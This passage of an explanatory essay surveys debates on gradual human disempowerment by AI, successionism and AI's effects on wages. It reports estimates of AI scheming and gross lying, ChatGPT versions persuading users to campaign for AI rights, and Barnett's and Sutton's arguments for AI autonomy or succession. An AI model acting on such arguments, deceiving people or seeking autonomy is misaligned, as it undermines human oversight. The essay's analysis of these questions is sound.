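Davidson's rulers depend on truthful assistants, and AI advice is also central to an objection that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised when readers discussed the paper on LessWrong, an online forum. He supposes that engineers have achieved "single-single alignment", in which one AI system reliably serves one person. Before shareholders let an AI reorganise their company, they can ask what would happen to them. If the answer is that they would lose control, they will choose something else. This doesn't require a treaty or public spirit, because even selfish people have good reason to ask if they want to keep their power. AI could still run the company day to day, as long as its human owners decide how to spend the profits.

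Greenblatt draws on Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption". If a misaligned AI has a good way to gain influence, people with equally capable aligned AI can copy it, and so keep roughly the share of influence they began with. Christiano acknowledged an exception. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to shaping the long-term future, while people control 99% and devote a tenth of it. The AI's share of the effort is then

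1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

People who neglect the future, or ignore good advice about it, lose ground. On this argument, the loss happens once and does not keep growing.

In the same discussion, another safety researcher, Fabien Roger, listed three conditions that would need to hold for people to stay informed. AI must be honest enough that its makers can prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements. Societies must not give AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before they are confident the systems are aligned. And there must be no global war that threatens to destroy humanity or go on forever. Under these conditions, Roger argued, owners and politicians would know what their AI systems were doing and could change them. He was not sure the conditions would hold, and put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%, and the chance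 of gross lying without scheming, despite some effort to prevent it, at perhaps 10%. He also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods.

One of the paper's authors replied that people could become seriously disempowered without any of the three conditions fully failing. He expected the condition about AI rights to fail first.

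### Whose adviser is it?

Kulveit's main reply is that few people will own such an adviser. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (Kulveit, 2025), he writes that a superhuman AI is unlikely to be a faithful representative that you run in your garage. A powerful company or a government will probably have built it, and weaker AI systems will already have changed that institution's goals. In the LessWrong discussion, he imagined a citizen asking a wise AI for help. The AI politely agrees that people are losing their influence and that the government needs massive reform, but says it cannot advise on destabilising the government because government-aligned overseers are watching. It then offers some tips on mental health.

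People can also ignore good advice. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, proposed a "law of conservation of wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies its users' foolish preferences will not make them wise. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world about price controls in Venezuela, but he either did not ask or did not listen. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials blocked some testing for the virus. Byrnes doubts that anyone asked whether this was a good idea, because junior officials would have asked what the standard procedure was, and senior officials would have asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them.

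Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* analyses 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that the AI had shaped a user's beliefs, values or actions so much that it fundamentally compromised their judgement. It found that the potential for severe cases was rare, appearing in about 100 to 1,000 of every million conversations, depending on the subject. This rarity gives some support to Greenblatt. But the study concerns private users, and it does not show whether a board of directors would heed a warning if doing so cost the company money.

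Advice may also come too slowly to be useful. One of the paper's authors imagined two teams of people and AI in competition. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while team B asks for the same thing on condition that its humans stay in charge. He expected A to win and its humans to lose control. Greenblatt replied that with solved alignment the condition would cost B almost nothing. Without it, he worked through a race between two companies. B's starting position is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If caution is free, B wins half the time. If B stops for a month to work on safety, it wins only when it began more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six. If the month's work succeeds half the time, then

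P(B wins with its humans in charge) = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Greenblatt treats this as a large but one-time delay. If each new generation of AI required another month's pause, three generations would use up the largest lead B could have had, and its chance would fall to zero. So a great deal depends on whether people have to pause for safety once or with every new generation.

Even if everyone had a loyal AI adviser, people might not stay in control. One of the paper's authors, commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race or find new ways to threaten one another. He was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes cleverer together. Mowshowitz is pessimistic. He argues that if countries cannot agree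 to pause AI development, they will find it much harder to agree on limits to its use, because every firm and individual gains by breaking them.

Kulveit also complained that his critics keep shifting the problem from one system to another. Those who expect people to lose economic power count on the state to redistribute income, those who worry about the state count on culture and democracy, and those who worry about culture hope for an economic remedy. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of them fail if every system stops depending on people at the same time. Commenters on the post thought he was reading too much into people's reactions, since many had simply seen a summary and found it implausible. One asked for detailed scenarios, such as how the state might look in five years, and Roger had made a similar request. The paper's general account of incentives does not show how a particular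 president or shareholder would lose power after an honest warning.

### A process with no opposition in it

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He writes that both describe only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. In neither does he find balancing feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it.

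In the freight example from the competition argument, companies that delegated everything to AI grew from 10% of the market to 90% in about 22 years. Suppose instead that public hostility grows with their market share, and that boycotts, strikes and new rules wear down their advantage until it vanishes at a share of 50%. (The 50% is invented, like the other figures.) The competitive pressure at the start would be almost the same, but the companies' share would level off near half the market instead of reaching 90%.

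Jedlička's balancing feedback begins with how people interpret events, because they respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for their dismissal may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. He expects some groups to defend the AI industry because they depend on it for their living, and others to oppose it because they lose work or freedom. Countries will also differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly, the Chinese Communist Party can restrict both AI and public debate about it, and the United States regulates less. Jedlička therefore expects several paths, some of which may reverse, whereas the paper predicts a single global outcome.

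He calls one possible turning point the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold, such as the arrival of AI that rapidly improves itself, after which change becomes extremely fast. The social singularity is a break in social life that people cause because they expect that threshold, whether or not it ever comes. Their response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation alone would not count. A prediction that AI will displace everyone could then turn out false because enough people believed it and acted in time.

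Jedlička overstates what the paper omits. Kulveit and colleagues do describe balancing feedback, which they call explicit alignment, but they expect it to weaken as people lose economic power. His objection would be stronger against their confidence that it will weaken before people use it. Differences between countries may not help either, because selection depends on such differences, and a strict country could lose ground to a permissive one.

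He also doesn't predict that people will win. He writes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people could still lose control permanently. Society might also follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He offers his historical comparisons as aids to thought and gives no method for working out which path is likely. His paper therefore makes a smooth loss of control less plausible, but it doesn't make it more plausible that people would stay in control.

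### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, that AI would transform society roughly as electricity did, over decades. They distinguished advances in AI methods from building useful products, and from the slow changes in habits, organisations and laws that let people benefit. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Safety concerns also slow adoption. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital.

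In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected that more and more of people's work would be supervising AI. They also doubted that competition always rewards recklessness. Uber and Cruise, for example, gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo expanded.

Their position has become more conditional since then. Later in 2025 they explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. In November they published a joint statement with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of strong artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if people built and deployed it in the near future, and that AI should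 not make important decisions or control critical systems.

The rapid growth of METR's time horizon reflects progress in AI methods and is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or ministries will reorganise. But slow adoption only delays the outcome that the competition argument predicts, and doesn't refute the argument. In the freight example, the change took decades and didn't require anyone to adopt anything quickly.

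### Where these views part from the competition argument

Davidson, Greenblatt and Roger all take power concentration seriously, so they are not promising that most people would keep their influence. Their disagreements with Kulveit and colleagues, and those of the other critics, come down to these points:

1. **Misalignment.** Kulveit and colleagues think AI that obeys its developers could still disempower everyone. Davidson and Greenblatt think that some humans would probably keep control of such AI, though neither claims to have proved it.
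2. **The people at the top.** Kulveit expects leaders to become servants of their institutions. The critics expect them to notice the danger and use their formal powers to protect themselves.
3. **The price of safety.** Competition removes cautious people if they must pay for safety in every round. Greenblatt expects one large payment, after which aligned AI can compete on equal terms.
4. **Advice.** Greenblatt and Roger expect powerful people to have honest AI and to listen to it. Kulveit doubts that it would be theirs, and Byrnes doubts that they would listen.
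5. **Opposition.** Kulveit and colleagues expect people's means of resistance to fade as machines replace them. Jedlička expects conflict early enough to change the course of events, though not necessarily for the better.
6. **Time.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt over decades while people keep supervising AI. The competition argument allows for decades too, but predicts that the supervisors will steadily lose ground to rivals who do without them.

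## The case that replacement could be welcome

David Duvenaud's estimate of the probability of doom fell steeply when he assumed, for the sake of argument, that a future of flourishing competition was good in itself. Successionists actually believe something like this. Many of them share his forecast that machines will outgrow human control, but they think the gain could outweigh the loss. They disagree about what should replace humanity and what should happen to the people already alive.

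### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view its best-known image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which describes robots as humanity's children, who would inherit human culture and carry it further. He called future machines "ourselves in more potent form", a phrase Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them and disagree with them, so if AI systems are children, replacement is a kind of inheritance. The comparison works less well for people who didn't build the machines and want their own children to inherit the world.

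Whether replacement could be welcome also depends on how much the machines inherit from people. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a researcher at a major AI company who was content for humans not to survive. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on because the AIs had been trained on human text. By that standard, a library would also be humanity's heir, since it preserves human text.

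Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over, Vox reports. The word comes from animal ethics, where it means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Page also dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense", according to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives his reasons in detail.

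Musk's own view has become less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people, though Musk did not say what should happen to people afterwards. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis is more explicit. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes Davis's suggestion that humanity's purpose might be to create its successors, even if humanity then dies out.

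### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience, set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build superintelligence.
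4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented by technology. His argument depends most on the fourth step. Davidson and Greenblatt would dispute that step, since they expect the owners of loyal AI to keep power.

Succession could be inevitable without being good, and Sutton grants that some possible outcomes are bad. He is optimistic because designed minds could understand and improve their own design, whereas people have so far made new minds only by having children, without understanding how those minds work. He ranks this change with the appearance of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of it. He also compares AI systems to children. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked a journalist whether a parent would want a button to turn off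 a child who did the wrong thing.

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship would not settle much, since nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were human descendants. He wanted people to give AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, and thought it aggressive to insist that the whole future develop as one wishes. But he added that change should be voluntary, not imposed. That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that people "should not resist succession", because people are free to refuse a voluntary change.

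### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks humans should be replaced only by a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond them that they would want it to replace them. His interview series asks how people should define and create one. In September 2025 he organised a symposium on worthy successors in New York, where he compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness. The flame may be the most precious thing in the universe, and if AI could carry it further than people can, he asked, shouldn't people let it? In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once held a similar view but now rejects it, interprets Faggella as saying that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

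This standard would rule out many AI takeovers, including one by a machine that covered the planet in factories but felt nothing. The astronomer Martin Rees set the same condition in an interview with Faggella titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Another of Faggella's guests, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, proposed that the successor should be a wiser civilisation that includes AI, which need not involve replacing anybody.

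In Faggella's image, the flame can pass from one torch to another without the first going out. Even if AI should carry consciousness to the stars, it doesn't follow that people should step aside. He also needs a reason why people and AI could not coexist, such as competition for energy or land.

The wider movement has the same ambiguity. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want to build successors from scratch from those who want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Some in the second group expect ordinary humans to survive alongside the new beings. Torres thinks this is implausible because the new beings would have little use for ordinary humans and would want their resources for other purposes.

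### Hanson on values that drift anyway

The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values would drift even without AI. Most people overlook this when they compare a future of alien machine values with one in which humans keep roughly today's values. Given enough time, the values of human descendants might appal anyone alive now, much as a modern city might appal a medieval monk. Somebody who objects to AI only because its values would be strange should therefore object to distant human descendants too.

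The point is a good reply to anyone who expects human values to stay the same, but it doesn't show that every kind of drift is equally acceptable. Human descendants would probably still feel pain and care for their children, whatever they came to think about politics or God. An AI might lack both traits from the start.

### Barnett's case for peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, offers an argument that doesn't require humanity to end. He distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful case, humans lose much of their share of wealth, social power, prestige and decision-making to AI systems without major violence or catastrophe, and the two continue to live together cooperatively. He doesn't count it as peaceful if AI systems later turn on people, subvert the law until humans have no rights, take all their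 wealth, or heat the atmosphere until nobody can survive.

Barnett compares humans to Europe's landowning aristocracy. Industrialisation ended the aristocrats' dominance, but many of them stayed rich or got richer by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth was not taken from them. Humans might similarly hold a small share of a vastly larger economy. Barnett thinks individual people could do well under this relative disempowerment.

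He then argues that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems may deserve autonomy. People let children grow up, acquire legal freedoms and become powerful, and he sees no reason to deny the same freedoms to an AI with the same mental capacities because it runs on silicon. He asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite its preferences whenever it develops plans of its own. Most people would be horrified, yet he thinks many alignment researchers propose something similar for AI. He accepts that caution is sensible, because nobody has experience of how such systems behave as they grow more capable. He would therefore extend freedoms gradually and restrain any systems that commit crimes.

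Barnett also thinks giving AIs autonomy would make people safer, because an AI that can own property and pursue its goals within the law has less reason to rebel than one that faces deletion for having the wrong preferences. Fabien Roger, by contrast, wanted confidence in alignment to come first, because he thinks property rights could let misaligned systems build up power that people cannot take back. Much depends on whether an AI that kept growing stronger would still obey the law once it no longer needed the law's protection.

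One critic asked how independent AI systems would get rich. The classes that overtook the aristocracy got rich by earning wages, but AI systems can copy themselves cheaply, so competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them. Barnett replied that some systems would become independent by accident, because alignment is imprecise or because an AI built to serve a billionaire might keep operating after the billionaire's death.

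The case depends heavily on its definition of peaceful replacement. Barnett has described an outcome that many people might accept, but a peaceful outcome is not necessarily stable. Duvenaud worried that a community living on a small share would eventually lose it to neighbours with better uses for the land.

### The argument in premises

Behind several of these views lies one moral argument:

1. A being's value depends on its mind, not on its species or on what it is made of.
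2. AI systems could hold as much of this value as people do, or more.
3. People should want the future with the most value in it, whoever holds that value.
4. Anyone who prefers a human future to a more valuable AI future is therefore biased.

Page's accusation skips the steps between the first line and the last. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which is easy to overlook.

Many opponents of successionism accept the first premise, which explains why it would be wrong to torture an intelligent visitor from another planet. But the premise may commit them to more than they expected. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three books on the moral standing of animals and machines, as scientists increasingly take insect sentience seriously. If sentience is what counts, sheer numbers might give insects a claim against people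 too. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the first premise, or to doubt that value simply adds up.

The first premise also does not imply that people are replaceable. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and that people should therefore preserve humanity. They consider an artificial successor only when something such as climate change or an incurable virus has already brought humanity close to extinction.

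### If the successors feel nothing

The second premise could fail completely. If the successors had no experiences, they might build telescopes and write symphonies with no one there to enjoy them. For people who think value lies in experience, such a world would be worth no more than an empty one.

Barnett gives two reasons to expect conscious AI. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests that it is useful and might arise in machines that behave in similar ways. Agents that act in the real world also need perception and long-term planning, which he thinks may be enough for some forms of consciousness. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, on which a being matters morally if it has meaningful preferences, so an AI could matter even if it didn't feel pleasure and pain as people do. Someone who thinks that experience is essential has to rely more on the two reasons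 for expecting conscious AI. Those reasons are weak, because evolution may have produced consciousness in animals by a route that engineers don't follow.

An AI's own statements are poor evidence of whether it feels anything, because a system that is good at persuading people would be convincing either way. Kulveit points out that some versions of ChatGPT had already persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights, though these versions had not necessarily made any progress in moral philosophy.

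This uncertainty matters to successionists too. A commenter on Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* (2025) argued that almost nobody, on reflection, wants non-sentient machines to inherit the universe. He said that even Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a movement for faster AI development and writes as Beff Jezos, seemed to expect sentient successors and to be unhappy with a future without them.

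### Valuable to whom?

Samuel attacks the third premise. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that no cosmic observer assigns it. Humans are valuable to humans, so they need not accept their own destruction just because a different species would score higher on some neutral scale. She is replying directly to Sutton, who asks people to take "the point of view of the universe".

Her reply shows why people may refuse to treat themselves as exchangeable, but they still have other obligations. A conscious AI's life would have value to the AI, just as a pig's life has value to the pig. If humans could ignore what has value only to others, they could do whatever they liked to both.

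Panickssery makes a more personal case against replacement. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter and kinder people could take their place. She could accept very gradual improvement in which each generation endorses and produces the next, as happened on the way from apes to humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

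A commenter objected that having a drive is no reason to endorse it, since people also have a hardwired urge to hurt those who oppose them, and most try to suppress it. Another replied that the urge to hurt people sabotages other things they care about, but a preference for humans doesn't have to. The first commenter answered that this preference could do so too, if wanting a world full of humans left no room for sentient AI systems that would add to the total joy.

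The dispute depends on whether preferring one's species is more like preferring one's family or one's race. Most people admire loyalty to family and condemn loyalty to race. Preferring one's species resembles family loyalty in that it involves descent and a shared form of life, but it resembles racial loyalty when people use it to deny others basic protection. Partiality may therefore justify some acts and not others. A mother may spend her savings on her own children, but she may not enslave another family's children to pay for their schooling. By the same reasoning, people could decline to create successors, or refuse to give up their place to them, and still owe decent treatment to any conscious AI that existed.

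### Choosing successors later

A person could accept all the premises and still want to wait. In an appendix to his essay, Kulveit allows that some future version of humanity might want to hand over to AI. But he thinks people should improve first, because they are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually or together. A handover that a wiser humanity chose after long reflection would be very different from one forced by competition.

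A rough calculation shows the appeal of waiting. Let a human future be worth 1, a future of conscious successors worth *k*, and a future of machines without experiences worth 0. Let *c* be the probability that the successors would be conscious. Replacing people now has an expected value of *ck*. Suppose that people instead wait until they can tell, hand over only if the successors are conscious, and lose a fraction *d* of the successors' future through the delay. Waiting is then worth *ck*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *c*), which is better than replacing people now whenever

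*k* < (1 − *c*) / (*cd*).

If the odds of consciousness are even and people wait a thousand years out of a possible billion, *d* is one-millionth. Waiting is better unless the successors' future is worth more than a million times the human one. But if there is a 1% chance that people destroy themselves and any successors during the wait, *d* rises to about 0.01, and the threshold drops to roughly a hundred. Somebody who imagines trillions of blissful minds spread across galaxies might still be in a hurry. (All these inputs are invented, and the calculation ignores the risk that a hasty replacement goes wrong in other ways.)

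Waiting also works only if people can eventually tell which machines are conscious, and if they still have the power to choose by then. Gradual disempowerment would take away that power, so even people who expect to give up control one day have a reason to keep it for now.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities, which he thinks is much better than locking in present human values. Teslo calls views of this kind "handover" and distinguishes them from wanting human extinction, because humanity would survive but no longer direct its own future. She finds it unclear how people could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent, or what role their consent would play. Mowshowitz (2026),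 in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes the idea, but the only less bad plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

### Why the view might spread

Kulveit asks why people come to believe in succession and sets aside whether they are right. Ideas often spread because they relieve a tension between things a person already believes. AI developers, for example, may think that their work could be catastrophic and also that they are good people. Expecting one's skills to become obsolete is sad, thinking about extinction is frightening, and people who have seen technology improve their lives find it hard to believe that progress will now end badly. People also want to be on the winning side. Successionism relieves all of these tensions at once by letting developers see themselves as heroes, obsolete workers see themselves as proud parents, and everyone believe that the future will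 turn out well.

He expects the pull to be strongest among people close to AI development. One sign of this is Teslo's estimate, reported by Williams (2026) in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is higher inside AI companies. But Teslo's figure is based on her impression, not a survey, and handover is a milder view than successionism. People who already liked the idea may also have been more likely to join AI companies.

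Correctly explaining why a belief spreads does not refute it. A tired driver may believe that a bridge is safe because he wants to get home, and the bridge may be safe. But the explanation can remove one reason for confidence in the belief, because if people would have adopted it whether or not it was true, their agreement is little evidence for it. A commenter on the essay complained that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same piece about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had notes on that, and conceded that he could have used several examples. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately in his appendix.

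### How many people hold it

Nobody seems to have polled the public on whether a worthy AI should replace humanity. Samuel writes that the view is not fringe, citing the people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI who attended Faggella's symposium. Their attendance shows that the idea has reached influential companies, but not how many of their staff believe it, and Samuel herself describes a range of opinion in the room. Successionism did not seem common even in San Francisco to Teslo, who had recently moved there.

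Polls on related questions suggest that few Americans would welcome replacement by AI. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 US adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. In its survey, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI (Teslo, 2026, *Building an unpopular world*). In an October 2026 poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

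Some respondents may have doubted that the AI would be as good as promised, so their answers do not show what they would think of a successor that really was conscious and kind. Majority opinion also cannot settle whether the moral argument is sound. The figures matter more for Sutton's condition that the change be voluntary. Most Americans would apparently refuse if asked, but replacement does not require a vote. Millions of people could each freely choose an AI system for one task and together bring about a future that most of them had rejected.

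## Would income, property and votes protect people whose work is not needed?

People who did not want such a future would need some way to refuse it. Today most people's income and savings, and much of their political influence, come directly or indirectly from work. Kulveit and colleagues expect all three to weaken together as machines take over the work, while Davidson expects at least some owners to stay rich and in charge. Economists have modelled what would happen to wages in some detail, but they have much less evidence about who would own the machines or how a government would treat people it did not need.

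### Why wages can rise while workers' share falls

The labour share is the part of national income that people earn by working. How it changes as machines multiply depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap between machines and people when their relative cost changes. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, machines are of little use without people. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel) gives the example of a third hammer, which adds little while people have only two hands.

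A standard formula for this, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, is

*Y* = [0.4 *K*^ρ + 0.6 *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software), *L* is labour and σ is the elasticity. The weight of 0.4 on capital means workers receive 60% of income when *K* and *L* both equal 1.

If capital per worker rises 100-fold and σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and 100^0.5 is 10, so the bracket comes to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6. Output is 4.6 squared, or about 21. The workers' share is 0.6 / 4.6, or 13%, but their wage has risen 4.6-fold, from 0.6 to about 2.8 (13% of 21). If σ is 0.5 and capital rises by the same amount, then ρ is −1, the bracket comes to 0.604, and the workers' share is 0.6 / 0.604, or 99%.

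| Elasticity | Output, as a multiple of the start | Labour share | Wage, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 99% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 60% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 21 | 13% | 4.6 |
| Infinite | 41 | 1.5% | 1 |

A falling labour share means that owners' income is growing faster than workers' income. At an elasticity of 2, owners' income grows 46-fold. Workers may still be getting richer, because 13% of a large output can be more than 99% of a small one.

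Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, meaning that capital does not easily replace labour. They expect advanced robots to change this because such robots could be useful without human workers, but past estimates cannot test that prediction.

### Could the share reach zero?

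The economist Brian Albrecht thinks people too often jump from "the labour share will fall" to "the labour share will vanish". *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) gives two conditions, either of which would make it vanish. One is that machines and people are perfect substitutes in every task. He says labour would then be worthless, but that is too strong. In the formula above, the wage only stops rising, and the labour share falls to zero only if the stock of machines keeps growing.

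The other condition is that substitution is easy and capital grows without limit. People keep adding machines only while the return on one more machine covers its loss of value and rewards them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward at 3–5% a year. He thinks the newest AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. One more machine would then have to return at least 33% a year.

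The CES example shows why the return investors require matters. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2 and the economy starts with capital worth one year's output. The return on an extra unit of capital starts at 40% and falls as capital accumulates, but never goes below 16%. If investors require 33%, they stop adding capital when it has roughly doubled, and workers keep about 52% of income. If they require only 13%, they never stop, and the labour share falls towards zero.

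Albrecht's objection is weaker than it looks, because chips lose value mainly when better ones get cheaper. If the price of computing falls by 25% a year, the yearly cost of owning the same amount of it drops from 33% of today's price to 16% in about two and a half years, and after that nothing in the example stops accumulation. His point about other scarce inputs is stronger, since a shortage of land or energy could bring back diminishing returns. Even then, workers might not be much safer, because Albrecht allows that capital's share could settle at 70% or 80%, which would leave most households with a far smaller part of the economy than they have now.

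### Two models of where wages end up

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least. Output requires every task, so at first automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and wages rise. But displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, until there are enough people for all the remaining ones and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

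Labour can stop being scarce well before machines can do everything. In one set of simulations, machines start with 61% of tasks, and there are 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. Without further investment, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks, even though the other 18% still needed people. Investment raises that threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast new machines are built.

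| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, as output grows about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Gradual, then complete | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | Very fast | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Fast at first, with a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

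After the collapse, output in the full-automation scenarios grows by 18% a year, but the wage stays at a little over a third of its starting level. The dates come from assumptions about how soon full automation arrives, so they are not forecasts. Korinek and Suh also find that workers do worse when a natural resource is scarce. If that resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. It could also slow automation, but it would then give up a growing fraction of output.

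The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more cheerful result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, without which growth stops, from "supplementary" work, perhaps including live performance, which people value but the economy can grow without. In his analysis, machines eventually become able to do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Nobody would pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could do the same job. Wages therefore reach a ceiling while output grows with the supply of computing, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

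That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers combined. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But he also cites a possible long-run computing capacity of 10^54, and the brains' capacity would be negligible compared with that.

He argues that total wages would nevertheless end up at least as high as before AI. If they fell below that level, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. Some workers could still end up much worse off, especially if a new program suddenly automated the last task they were good at.

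The two models conflict less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to a floor equal to what people could produce without machines. Restrepo's model guarantees much the same level, because its baseline is an economy without computing. Korinek and Suh's workers start well above the floor because they are scarce and have machines to work with. They could keep their old wages in a zone without AI only if they took machinery and land with them, most of which other people own. Restrepo accepts that his argument doesn't hold when other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to increase the supply of some of them.

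Customers might also keep paying for human work because a human does it. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild taste for human performers could in theory raise labour's share of income to 100%. Once people have nearly all the satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, they spend each further dollar on concerts. He doubts this would happen, because machines could keep providing things that people never tire of, such as extra years of life, and going to a concert takes time from something that may be far more entertaining. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector now makes up 1.1% of the US economy, and its wages less than 0.6%.

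### Who would own the machines?

If wages stop mattering much, people's incomes will depend mainly on property. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects human owners to collect the income from AI systems. He adds that governments could tax these systems' earnings at more than 50% if they earned more than they cost to run.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disagrees. His main evidence is the landed aristocracy, which Barnett also uses as an example. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital, yet lost their dominance even in many countries that had no violent revolution. The new wealth was in factories and railways, and landowners knew far more about farms than about steel mills. They also could not have bought a small share of every business, because much of the growth came from small firms that expanded out of their own profits and never needed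 landowners' money.

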